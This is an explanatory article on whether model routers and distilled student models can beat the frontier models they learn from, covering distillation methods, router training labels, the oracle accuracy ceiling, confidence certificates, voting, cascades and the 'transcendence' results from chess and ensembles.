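# Can a router or a distilled model outperform the frontier models it learned from?

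## Teachers, students and routers

AI developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and developers usually do it to save money, since a small student can imitate a large teacher at a fraction of the running cost. They can also use the same outputs to train a router, a model that reads a problem and sends it to one of several other models instead of answering it. Students and routers both learn from frontier models, the most capable models of their day, and developers sometimes claim that the small model outperforms the frontier models it learned from. That claim can mean several things, and the grounds for it differ between a student and a router.

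*Training an Agentic Router for Optimal Cost-Performance on SWE Tasks* (Becker and Garg, June 2026) compares three coding models on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Becker and Garg's company, Applied Compute, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra attempt each task three times, and used software tests to check which of the 4,473 attempts had fixed the bug. Opus passed 83.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 77.6%. Nemotron passed only 71.0% of the time, but its price was about a third of the others'.

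Becker and Garg used those attempts to train a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to predict which of the three larger models would do best on a given task, with ties going to the cheapest. They left the patches out of the training data. The result is a router, which can choose a model without being able to fix bugs itself. Applied Compute could instead have trained the small model on the successful patches so that it learned to fix bugs, which would have made it a student. With the router, every answer still comes from one of the larger models, at that model's rates.

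### Three forms of distillation

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The three common forms of distillation differ in whether the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities and in where the training text comes from.

The oldest form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, observed that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. A student that learns both numbers learns something about how the teacher generalises. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network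 made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the probabilities of a larger network, which made 67. For a language model, the student typically minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each token, Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)], where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token v. The sum is zero only when the two distributions agree.

Training on written answers needs less access to the teacher. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, studied machine translation, where there are too many possible sentences to list the probability of each. For each sentence in the training set, they kept the highest-scoring translation that a search of the teacher's outputs found, then trained the student on those translations as if they were correct. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss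 in quality. This method works even with a "black-box" teacher, one that returns only text, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out. It is often the only option for a firm that rents its teachers through a paid interface.

A student trained only on a fixed set of its teacher's texts doesn't learn to continue from its own mistakes, so one early mistake can lead it into situations its training did not cover, where it makes another. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher supply its probabilities at every token. Averaged over students of several sizes, the improvement over the starting student was 2.1 times that of older methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

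Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares the older approach to watching a chess grandmaster play, and the on-policy approach to having a coach grade each of your own moves. In its version, the penalty on a token is the logarithm of the student's probability for it minus the logarithm of the teacher's. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The final answer was wrong but drew no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it. The score measures how likely the teacher would be to write the token at that point, not whether the answer is true.

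### Two kinds of router label

A router's pool is the set of models it can call. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. For each model in the pool, the router estimates the probability p that the model will answer the problem correctly. It then picks the model with the highest value of (1 − λ)p − λc, where c is the model's cost and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator sets. At λ = 0, the router ignores cost and picks the model with the highest p. The router must estimate p before it has seen any model's answer, so its choices depend heavily on the labels it learned from.

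A developer can get labels for training a router by describing the pool of models to a frontier model, showing it a problem and asking which member should take it. A router trained on the replies is also a student, since it imitates the frontier model's judgement about which model to use. In a related method, *SWRouter* (2026) has a judge model give each candidate's response an integer score, then uses the best and worst scorers as the router's positive and negative examples.

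The other source is graded outcomes, which record whether each model's answer matched a known solution or passed a test. *LLM Router* (2026) builds such a record from exam questions and programming problems, with one entry, right or wrong, for each model on each question. On 61.5% of the questions, some of the frontier models in its pool were right and others were wrong.

The evidence so far favours graded outcomes, at least for coding. In *TwinRouterBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which work through a task in many steps and allow a router to pick a different model at each one. The researchers took successful runs by a strong model, swapped in cheaper models one step at a time and reran the task to see whether it still passed. They found 147 steps that needed the most expensive tier of models. They then described the available models to Claude Opus 4.6, including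 each one's success rate, and asked it to choose among them. Opus picked the top tier on 7 of the 147 steps, and by the benchmark's scoring it failed all 40 tasks.

That result came from one model with one prompt, as Yang and colleagues note, and a better prompt might have helped. But Becker and Garg got a similar result when they used each of their three frontier models as a router. None did as well as the small router trained on test results. Yang and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on their verified labels. On 100 further tasks from two Python projects, the routed system solved 75 and Opus 4.6 alone solved 74. That difference is too small to show that routing improves accuracy, but the routed system cost 53% less.

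Older results are harder to interpret. LMSYS's *RouteLLM*, a set of routers from 2024, learned from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, these routers did little better than random allocation. LMSYS then added about 1,500 questions with answer keys, less than 2% of the training data, and the best router reached 95% of GPT-4's performance while sending GPT-4 only 54% of the questions. LMSYS attributed the initial failure to the exam questions being unlike the chat data, so the improvement may have come as much from the new subject matter as from the answer keys. Training on labels from a model judge helped considerably on MT Bench, a set of chat tasks, but a model also grades that benchmark.

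Where an answer key exists, a judge's labels can differ widely from those produced by exact matching. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports gaps between the two of 13 percentage points on MMLU and 10.3 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and attributes them to the judge rewarding good explanations as well as right answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites the tendency of judges without a reference answer to give wrong answers too much credit.

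Graded outcomes contain information that no teacher supplied. A frontier model's faulty patch looks much like a sound one, so a learner that sees only the text has no reason to treat them differently. A failed test exposes the fault, and that information comes from the people who wrote the test. Results from hundreds of tasks show where each model fails and the others do not, which none of the models could observe. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reaches a related conclusion in a simplified mathematical setting, where a model retrains on synthetic data that a verifier has filtered. A good verifier adds outside knowledge to the training, a biased one makes the model less accurate, and in the long run the model converges on the verifier's knowledge. Distillation can use the same test results as a router, because a developer can discard a teacher's failed answers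 before training a student.

Grades are noisy, because a model may solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) therefore builds its labels from repeated runs and reworded versions of each problem, and reports steadier and more effective routers. Becker and Garg's data has the same problem. GPT-5.5 was the outright best model on only 22 of the 497 tasks, and on 18 of those it won by a single run, which could easily be luck.

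Commercial products sometimes mix the two kinds of label. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and that learns from users' preferences, their decisions to switch models and measured correctness. OpenAI later withdrew the router from the free and $5 plans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

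### Three meanings of "better"

Applied Compute's three models had an average pass rate of 77.3%. A router that picked among them at random would score about the same, so beating the teachers' average is a low bar. It is much harder to beat the best single model, the one in the pool with the highest average accuracy on the whole workload. Here that is Opus, and a router would have to pass more than 83.4% of the tasks to beat it, regardless of cost. "Better" can also mean equal accuracy for less money, and then the developer's choice of comparison model matters a good deal.

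Becker and Garg's router passed about 76% of tasks held out from its training. They describe this as essentially GPT-5.5's quality for about 25% less cost, which is a real saving. They also write that a trained router can beat the best single model if it learns enough, and they close with the promise of "better performance, lower cost". Their router did perform better than Nemotron alone, but it was no more accurate than Opus.

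Many public claims mix these meanings. LMSYS advertised large savings "without compromising quality" while reporting 95% of GPT-4's performance. *Beyond GPT-5* (2025), subtitled "Making LLMs Cheaper and Better", claims higher accuracy but also gives an example in which the system reaches 90% of the performance of GPT-5-medium, a version of GPT-5, at 63% lower cost. It also reports the highest performance of any model at each fixed level of spending, which is useful but does not by itself put a system above the best model at any price. The full title of vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026) promises that collaboration between models will "Beat Frontier Models", while the opening paragraphs explain how routers cut costs. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) say more plainly that some designs try to surpass single models by exploiting their specialities, but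 that the primary goal of routing is to reduce cost.

The word "teacher", like "better", can be ambiguous when a student learns from several models, because it can mean one of them or their combined prediction. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks and averaged their predictions. A single network of the same design classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, the average of the ten reached 61.1%, and a student trained to match that average, with some help from the correct labels, reached 60.8%. The student beat a typical member of the group but not the group's combined prediction.

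A router returns an answer from one model in its pool, whereas an orchestrator such as Sakana's Fugu can call several models in sequence and combine their work. If every model in the pool gets a problem wrong, the router does too. To outscore the best single model, a router has to send some problems to other models and gain more correct answers than it loses by doing so.

Suppose the best model solves 83 problems out of 100 and the router sends 20 of the 100 to other models. If those models solve 5 that the best model would have missed and miss 3 that it would have solved, the total rises to 85. If they solve 3 that it would have missed and miss 5 that it would have solved, the total falls to 81, though the cost may fall by much more. A router that chooses only by overall strength sends every problem to the best model and ties with it. Even a router that always made the best choice would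 have scored only 89.0% in Becker and Garg's data.

That ceiling does not apply to a student, which composes its own answers and may solve a problem that none of its teachers solved. But imitation does not particularly encourage this, because the training objective rewards agreement with the teacher, including its mistakes. If a student does outperform its teachers, something other than faithful copying must explain it.

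## The limit on choosing between models

A router can only return answers from the models in its pool, so the problems that every model gets wrong limit its accuracy, however well its developer trains it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) states this limit for current language models and proves it in a few lines.

Two invented models, A and B, make the argument easier to follow. Each answers the same 100 problems, and an answer key gives these counts:

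| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| A wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A is the best single model, with 80 right answers.

### The ceiling and its proof

Let β be the all-wrong rate, the share of problems that every model in the pool gets wrong. Here β is 12%. The router can only return wrong answers on those problems, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β, or 88%. The oracle, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, reaches this limit.

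The largest possible gain over the best single model is (1 − β) − a, where a is that model's accuracy. Since 1 − a is the probability that the best single model is wrong, this limit equals P(best single model wrong) − β. In the example, it is 20% − 12%, or 8 percentage points, from the eight problems that only B solved. The 80 problems that A already solves and the 12 that neither model solves add nothing to the gain.

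A low all-wrong rate, β, therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain. If β were 1% and the best model scored 98%, perfect routing would add one percentage point.

A router can't be more accurate than its best model if that model, A, is at least as likely as every other to be right on every problem. Sending a problem to another model, B, changes the expected number of right answers by p_B − p_A, where p_A and p_B are the two models' chances of being right on that problem. That change is zero or negative on every problem, and so is the sum. The router can still cut costs. Josef Chen treats this limit on accuracy as textbook background, along with its converse, that a perfectly informed router would gain some accuracy if no model is the best choice on every problem.

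### When the oracle counts luck

The argument uses probabilities, p_A and p_B, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose A solves a problem 60% of the time and B solves it 50% of the time. If each model answers once, independently, there is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that only B is right. The oracle would then count the problem as one that a router could have got right by choosing B, although A was more likely to solve it.

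Teng-Ruei Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, derives a tighter limit for this case. If a router commits to one model before seeing an answer, its chance of success on each problem is at most that of the model most likely to solve it. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most the average of these highest chances across all problems. In an extreme example, each of ten models has a 10% chance of solving a problem. A router that calls one of them succeeds 10% of the time. If the models answer independently, at least one of the ten succeeds 65% of the time, so the oracle's expected score is 65%.

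Guessing has a similar effect on multiple-choice tests. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017), which combines older kinds of classifiers, warns that a classifier may pick the right label by chance, which would inflate the oracle's score. If ten models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time.

Some of B's eight solo wins could therefore be luck, and the true limit could be below 88. The rest of the example assumes that both models would give the same answers again.

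### When switching pays

To beat A alone, a real router has to gain more right answers than it loses. It gains one by sending B a problem that only B can solve, and loses one by sending B a problem that only A can solve. Sending B any of the other 74 problems doesn't change the score, because on each of them A and B are both right or both wrong.

Let r be the fraction of the B-only problems that the router sends to B, and s the fraction of the A-only problems that it sends there. Its score is then

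80 + 8r − 18s.

If a router sends B half of the problems that only B solves and 10% of those that only A solves, it gains 4 problems and loses 1.8, for an average score of 82.2. If it sends B 25% of the problems that only A solves instead, it loses 4.5 and scores 79.5, which is worse than not routing. A router that sends B half of the problems that only B solves breaks even when it also sends B just over 22% of those that only A solves.

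The router gains accuracy only if 8r is greater than 18s, so it must be more than 2.25 times as likely to switch to B on a B-only problem as on an A-only problem. The ratio is this high because there are more A-only problems than B-only problems. A router that switches at random has r equal to s, so on average it loses one right answer for every ten problems it sends to B.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, report a case where the losses were larger. They ran four small models on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and took the answer of whichever model was most confident. Compared with always using the best model, this corrected 10 answers but introduced 13 new errors, lowering accuracy by three percentage points.

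A router can't treat two problems differently if they look the same to it, so its best policy is to pick the most accurate model for each group of problems that look alike. Shihab and colleagues define the attainable gain as the accuracy of this policy minus the accuracy of the best single model. The gain can never exceed the oracle gap, and it is zero if the same model leads in every group.

Suppose the router in the example can choose a model based only on whether a problem is about history or chemistry. If chemistry contains six of the B-only problems and two of the A-only ones, sending chemistry to B and history to A scores 84. If each subject instead contains four B-only problems and nine A-only ones, A does better in both, so routing by subject can't improve accuracy. The oracle scores 88 in both cases.

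Shihab and colleagues point out that one router's failure to improve performance doesn't prove that a better router would fail too. The prompt may contain a useful signal that the first router's design or training data didn't capture.

### Why saving money is easier

Now suppose A costs $1 per problem and B costs 10 cents. Using A for everything costs $100. On the 74 problems where the models agree, the choice of model doesn't affect accuracy, but it greatly affects cost, because B gives the same result for a tenth of the price. An ideal router would call A only for the 18 problems that need it and would solve 88 problems for $26.20.

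A much cruder router can still save money. Suppose it can only tell easy problems from hard ones, and the counts divide like this:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 47 | 15 |
| Only A right | 2 | 16 |
| Only B right | 1 | 7 |
| Neither right | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

If the router sends the easy problems to B and the hard ones to A, it solves 79 problems for $55. Compared with using A for everything, this saves 45% of the money and loses one right answer. Sending 50 random problems to B would save just as much but lose five right answers on average. The difficulty signal can't make the router more accurate than A alone, though, because A solves more of the easy problems (49 to B's 48) and more of the hard ones (31 to 22).

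A router can save money by recognising the many problems on which the cheaper, weaker model is good enough, but it can gain accuracy only by finding the few on which that model is better. Lu and colleagues saw signs that trained routers mostly lack this second ability. When only a few models in the pool could solve a problem, the routers they examined chose models in much the same proportions as on all problems. The routers seemed to have learned which models were strong overall.

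Even the router that scored 79.5 might be worth buying. If it also sent B half of the 74 problems on which the models agree, its bill would be about $59, a saving of 41% for a loss of half a point of accuracy. Saving money without losing accuracy would be harder, because the router would have to gain as many correct answers as it loses, or send B only problems on which the models agree.

How much accuracy to give up depends on what a right answer is worth. On the easy problems, B saves 90 cents per problem and is right 2 percentage points less often, so switching to B is worthwhile unless a right answer is worth more than $45. On the hard problems, B is right 18 points less often, which lowers the threshold to $5. The easy-to-B router is therefore the right choice, given the information available to it, if a right answer is worth between $5 and $45.

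Josef Chen proves the general version of this rule. With a fixed budget, the best policy uses the same exchange rate between cost and expected accuracy for every problem, as the usual router does with λ. The rate falls as the budget grows, and reaches zero once the budget covers the most accurate choice on every problem.

Shihab and colleagues also tested four cost-aware methods on eight small open models. The methods cost 22% to 38% less than using the best model on each benchmark, but their average accuracy was only slightly higher, at 70.0% to 71.0% compared with 69.9%.

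### A limit from one graded test set

A developer can estimate the ceiling before training a router by running every model in the pool on a sample of problems, grading the answers, and counting the problems that every model missed. Since the sample might contain an unusual number of these, Josef Chen turns the count into what he calls a certificate, a limit on the possible gain that holds with a chosen level of confidence.

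The certificate uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to bound an unknown proportion from a count. If the models all failed on K of n problems, the lower limit β_lo is the smallest all-wrong rate that would produce K or more such failures at least 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no lower than this. No router can then beat the best single model by more than

(1 − β_lo) − a.

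A and B both fail on 12 of 100 problems (K = 12, n = 100), so β_lo is about 7.1%. If A's true accuracy is 80%, the certificate limits the gain to about 12.9 points, compared with 8 points in the raw counts. A hundred problems are too few for a tight bound. With 120 joint failures in 1,000 problems, the limit would fall to about 9.7 points.

Josef Chen concludes that no policy of this kind is worth using if the bound is smaller than the overhead of running several models. That is true for a developer who wants only accuracy, but not for one who wants to save money, because the certificate doesn't account for price. The router that sends easy problems to B saves 45% without any gain in accuracy.

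The certificate is more useful for ruling out a gain than for predicting one. A bound of 12.9 points doesn't show that any router could gain even one point, since the prompts may not contain enough information to choose the right model. The calculation also assumes that future problems come from the same source as the test problems, so a limit calculated from a coding benchmark wouldn't be valid for a customer-service workload.

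Developers also often use the same test set to choose their best single model and to measure its accuracy. That model may have scored well partly by luck, which makes its accuracy look too high and the possible gain, its gap to the oracle, look too small. Shihab and colleagues prove that this method underestimates the gap on average and makes an ordinary confidence interval around it unreliable. They instead put a confidence interval around every model's accuracy, since any of them might be the true best, and another around the oracle's. For one estimated gap of 9.7 points, measured on 300 science questions, this widened the interval from 6.6–13.6 points to 1.6–18.1. A developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing the best model on one half of the data and measuring the gap on the other half.

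### Why pairwise correlation does not give β

Developers often judge a pool of models by the correlation between the models' errors. If two models tend to fail on the same problems, the correlation is high and using both seems to add little. This works for two models because the correlation and the two error rates are enough to calculate how often both fail. The correlation between A's errors and B's is about 0.33, which, combined with their error rates, shows that both fail on the same 12% of problems.

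With three or more models it no longer works. Josef Chen proves this with two pools of three models, which can be written out using just four equally common types of problem:

| Problem type | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three right | All three wrong |
| 2 | Only model 1 right | Only model 1 wrong |
| 3 | Only model 2 right | Only model 2 wrong |
| 4 | Only model 3 right | Only model 3 wrong |

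In both pools, every model is wrong half the time and any two models are wrong together a quarter of the time, so the correlation between their errors is zero. But β is zero in the first pool and 25% in the second, so the oracle would score 100% with the first and 75% with the second. No statistic calculated from pairs of models could distinguish the two pools.

Taking a majority vote reverses the order. In the first pool, most of the models are right only on problem type 1, so the vote scores 25%, half as much as any single model. In the second, the vote is right on types 2, 3 and 4 and scores 75%. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) gives a formula that explains the reversal. For three models, the vote's gain over the best member is

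1 − B − 3D + 2F,

where B is the best member's accuracy, D is the average rate at which two models fail together, and F is the rate at which all three fail. The vote fails if at least two models fail. Adding up the joint failures of the three pairs counts a problem once if exactly two models miss it and three times if all three do, so the formula has to give back 2F. With B and D fixed, failures by all three models help the vote, because they leave fewer problems on which two wrong models outvote a right one. They hurt a perfect router, which needs only one model to be right.

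The error in estimating β from pairs of models can grow as the pool gets larger. Josef Chen considers a workload in which no model can solve a fraction π of the problems, and each model fails independently on the rest with probability α. With m models, the all-wrong rate β is π + (1 − π)αᵐ. If π is 5% and α is 20%, β is 8.8% for two models and 5.03% for five, and adding more models cannot bring it below 5%. A Gaussian copula, a common statistical model, fitted to the pairwise correlations predicts that β will keep falling towards zero. In Chen's tests on competition mathematics with 67 models, the copula underestimated β by a factor of about 2.5.

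Much of this theory is older than language models. Researchers have long studied ensembles, which combine the outputs of several classifiers. Josef Chen credits the ceiling to the "Oracle combiner" described by the computer scientist Ludmila Kuncheva. This combiner counts an ensemble as right if any of its classifiers is right. Chen claims that the certificate and the application to current language models are new.

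Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of how differently the classifiers in an ensemble behave, and came to doubt that such measures were much use for building real ensembles. In one of their examples, two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, so a majority vote scores 100%. Replacing one of the good classifiers with a copy of the bad one drops the score to zero. But one of the measures, based on how evenly the votes are split, gives both groups its highest diversity rating.

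### Votes and cascades

The ceiling of 1 − β also applies to systems that call several models and then return one model's answer. A majority vote can't choose a right answer that no member gave. With two models, a vote that requires a strict majority can't beat the better model, because both models must be right for the vote to be right. A and B would score 62 under that rule.

A cascade calls a cheap model first and passes the problem to a stronger one if the first answer looks doubtful. Suppose B answers all 100 problems and a perfect checker spots its 30 mistakes. A then solves 18 of those 30, for a total of 88 right answers at a cost of $40. The cascade has an advantage over a router because it can check B's answer before calling A. But it can only return an answer from A or B, so it can't solve the 12 problems that both models get wrong.

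The checker matters a lot in practice. Josef Chen proves that if B's confidence is unrelated to whether B is right, a cascade does no better than passing problems to A at random, assuming that A is as accurate on the problems it receives as on the rest.

Votes and cascades can, however, exceed the tighter limit that Teng-Ruei Chen derives for random answers. That limit applies to a router that commits to one model in advance. A system that sees several answers before choosing has several chances to get a correct one.

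### What escapes the ceiling

A system can exceed 1 − β by returning an answer that none of the models gave when the developer measured β. It can do this in three main ways.

**Writing a new answer from several drafts.** One model may set up an equation correctly and then make an arithmetic mistake, while another calculates correctly from the wrong equation. A model that reads both drafts could use the good part of each. Sakana's Fugu and other systems that combine drafts could do this. The subtitle of Josef Chen's paper refers to a ceiling on "Mixture-of-Agents", a design in which a model reads several answers and then writes a new one. But his proof covers only systems that return a member's answer, so it doesn't apply to a mixture that writes its own.

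Averaging two models' probabilities can also solve a problem that both models get wrong, without generating any new text. Suppose model A gives answers X, Y and Z probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%, while model B gives them 15%, 40% and 45%. A picks X and B picks Z, but Y has the highest average, at 40%, so the combination is right if Y is correct.

**Switching models between steps of a task.** A coding agent might need to find a bug and then repair it. If A can do only the first step and B only the second, each fails alone, but a system that switches from A to B succeeds. With two models, a ten-step task allows 1,024 sequences, and the usual measurement of β covers only the two in which one model does every step. Switching can also do harm if one model misunderstands work the other started.

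A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A reliable verifier, such as a proof checker or a thorough set of tests, can then pick out a correct answer. That answer comes from a model in the pool, but not from the single attempt the developer recorded when measuring β.

Sampling one model several times can make a pool of different models less necessary. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) collected 30 answers from each of three models on 500 competition mathematics problems. Three attempts by the smallest model, which has 9 billion parameters, included a right answer about 98% of the time. One attempt by each of the three models did about as well. Achieving either result in practice would require a way to identify the right answer.

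When nothing can identify the right answer, developers often take the most common one, and drawing more samples may then lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The more samples it draws, the more likely the wrong answer is to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that this kind of voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested. Choosing the best number of samples for each problem, from one to 64, would have raised accuracy by 14 points for one model and 17 for another. Those figures assume the correct answers are already known, and the paper estimates the achievable gains at 10 to 12 points for the first model and 11 to 14 for the second.

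## How imitation could exceed the teacher

A student can exceed the router's limit of 1 − β. But distillation trains the student to match its teacher, which suggests that it can't be more accurate than the teacher.

### The case for a ceiling

The usual distillation loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)], reaches zero only when the student's probability for every token, q(v), equals the teacher's, p(v). A student with zero loss makes the teacher's mistakes as often as the teacher does, so its accuracy is the same. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Teacher* that the slope of this loss with respect to the student's raw score for a token is q(v) − p(v). Whenever the student gives a token a higher probability than the teacher does, training therefore lowers the token's score, even if the token was leading to a right answer.

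The argument assumes that the training text covers the situations the student will meet, since matching the teacher on arithmetic doesn't guarantee a match on law. It also assumes that the student is large enough to represent the teacher's probabilities and that training finds the minimum of the training loss, which often doesn't happen. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students with enough capacity still failed to match their teachers, even on the distillation data.

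When one of these assumptions fails, the student usually ends up below the teacher. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), students with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher by on-policy distillation. Without a separate reasoning phase, they reached 92%, 74% and 55% of the teacher's accuracy on mathematics. Most of their improvement came from problems they could already solve occasionally. Facts can be harder to pass on than methods. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in synthetic tests, students learned a procedure with over 95% accuracy but stalled at about 30% when the answers depended on facts they had never seen. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that improving the teacher can eventually make the student worse.

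But a student that differs from its teacher may also be better. Hinton and colleagues noted that a small student usually can't match its teacher exactly, and that it helps if the student errs towards the correct answer. They encouraged this by adding the true labels to the loss. To beat its teacher, a student has to be right more often than the teacher where their answers differ. Similarly, a router has to gain more right answers than it loses when it switches away from the best model.

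### Averaging out errors

Suppose three teachers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

or 78.4%. If all three make identical errors, the vote stays at 70%. If they give identical answers on a random half of the questions and err independently on the rest, it scores 74.2%.

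A student can learn this vote without anyone counting votes. Suppose it trains on all three teachers' answers to every question, with equal weight. On a question that two teachers get right, it learns to give the right answer a probability of two-thirds. Its score then depends on how it turns probabilities into answers:

| Teachers who are right | Share of questions | Right answers if the student samples | Right answers if it picks the likeliest |
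|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 34.3% | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Two | 44.1% | 29.4% | 44.1% |
| One | 18.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| None | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 70% | 78.4% |

A student that samples from its probabilities is no better than one teacher. A student that always picks its likeliest answer matches the vote.

A setting called the sampling temperature, τ, moves a model between these two behaviours. The model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. In the two-thirds case, the odds of the right answer stay at two to one at a temperature of 1, but rise to four to one at 0.5 and about a thousand to one at 0.1.

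### The transcendence theorem

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a general version of this result. They use "transcendence" for a model that scores higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data. In their setting, k experts each label an equal, random share of the same kinds of question. The learner has unlimited data and can represent any function, so it learns the average of the experts' distributions:

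f(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x),

where fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x.

At a temperature of 1, the learner's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so plain imitation can't beat the best expert in this setting. Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if its most likely answers do. Lowering the temperature is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because if most of the experts share a mistake, a lower temperature makes the learner repeat it more often.

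A student can outperform its teacher even when it learns from only one expert. Suppose the expert knows every answer but sometimes picks at random from all the options. The right answer is still the expert's most likely choice, so a student that imitates the expert and samples at low temperature will almost always pick it.

That case is less useful when the teacher is a language model, because its operator can lower the teacher's temperature too and get the same gain without a student. Comparing a low-temperature student with a teacher sampled at temperature 1 would mix up the effect of distillation with the effect of temperature. A student trained on several teachers does have an advantage, because it can reproduce their vote while only one model has to run.

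### Chess players as teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem on human experts, who have no temperature setting. They trained small models, each with 50 million parameters, on written records of games from the chess site Lichess. They used only games by players rated up to 1000 for one model, up to 1300 for another and up to 1500 for a third. The training data included the moves and results but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

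At a temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a chess rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. The 1500 model did not surpass the players it was trained on. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this pattern if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder at different moments.

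Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its training games were less varied. In common positions, the players' choices of move became more uniform as the rating limit rose. They argue that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. The evidence comes from three datasets, mostly from openings and endgames. Since the other two models also ended up near 1500, the limit may instead be how well a network of this size can play without seeing the board. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

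This kind of averaging probably helps less with frontier models than with amateur chess players, because the models' errors are more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading model families, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate models.

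On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also gave weak models as much influence as strong ones, which probably lowered its score further. A student that reproduced this vote perfectly would score lower than its best teacher.

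### Joining specialists

A student can also combine teachers that are good at different subjects. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) observes that people tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the typical answer to a question therefore learns about insects mostly from people who study them and about water mostly from hydrologists.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every expert labels an equal share of every kind of question. Suppose one teacher is always right about history and always wrong about chemistry, and another is the reverse. Each scores 50% on a test divided equally between the subjects. If each supplies half of the examples in both subjects, the student gives the right answer a probability of 50%, and lowering the temperature can't reliably improve on that. But if each teacher supplies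 90% of the examples in the subject it knows, the student scores 90% even at a temperature of 1.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give a condition that any two experts, a and b, must meet for this to work:

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (gₐ(x) − g_b(x))] > 0.

Here r is an expert's expected score on question x, g is the chance that a training example for that question came from that expert, and E is the average over the test questions. On the whole, the better expert on a question has to supply more of that question's training data. Cunningham notes that this is sometimes not true of human writing, for example when the people who write most about a conspiracy theory are the ones who believe it.

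Language models will answer questions on almost any subject, so a developer can't rely on them to specialise. The developer has to decide which teacher should supply which examples, and needs much the same graded outcomes as a router would. After training, though, the student doesn't have to choose between teachers.

Abreu and colleagues sort transcendence into three kinds: skill denoising, which averages out errors; skill selection, which takes each answer from the right specialist; and skill generalisation, which combines different experts' knowledge to answer questions none of them could answer alone. They tested all three with invented facts, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining.

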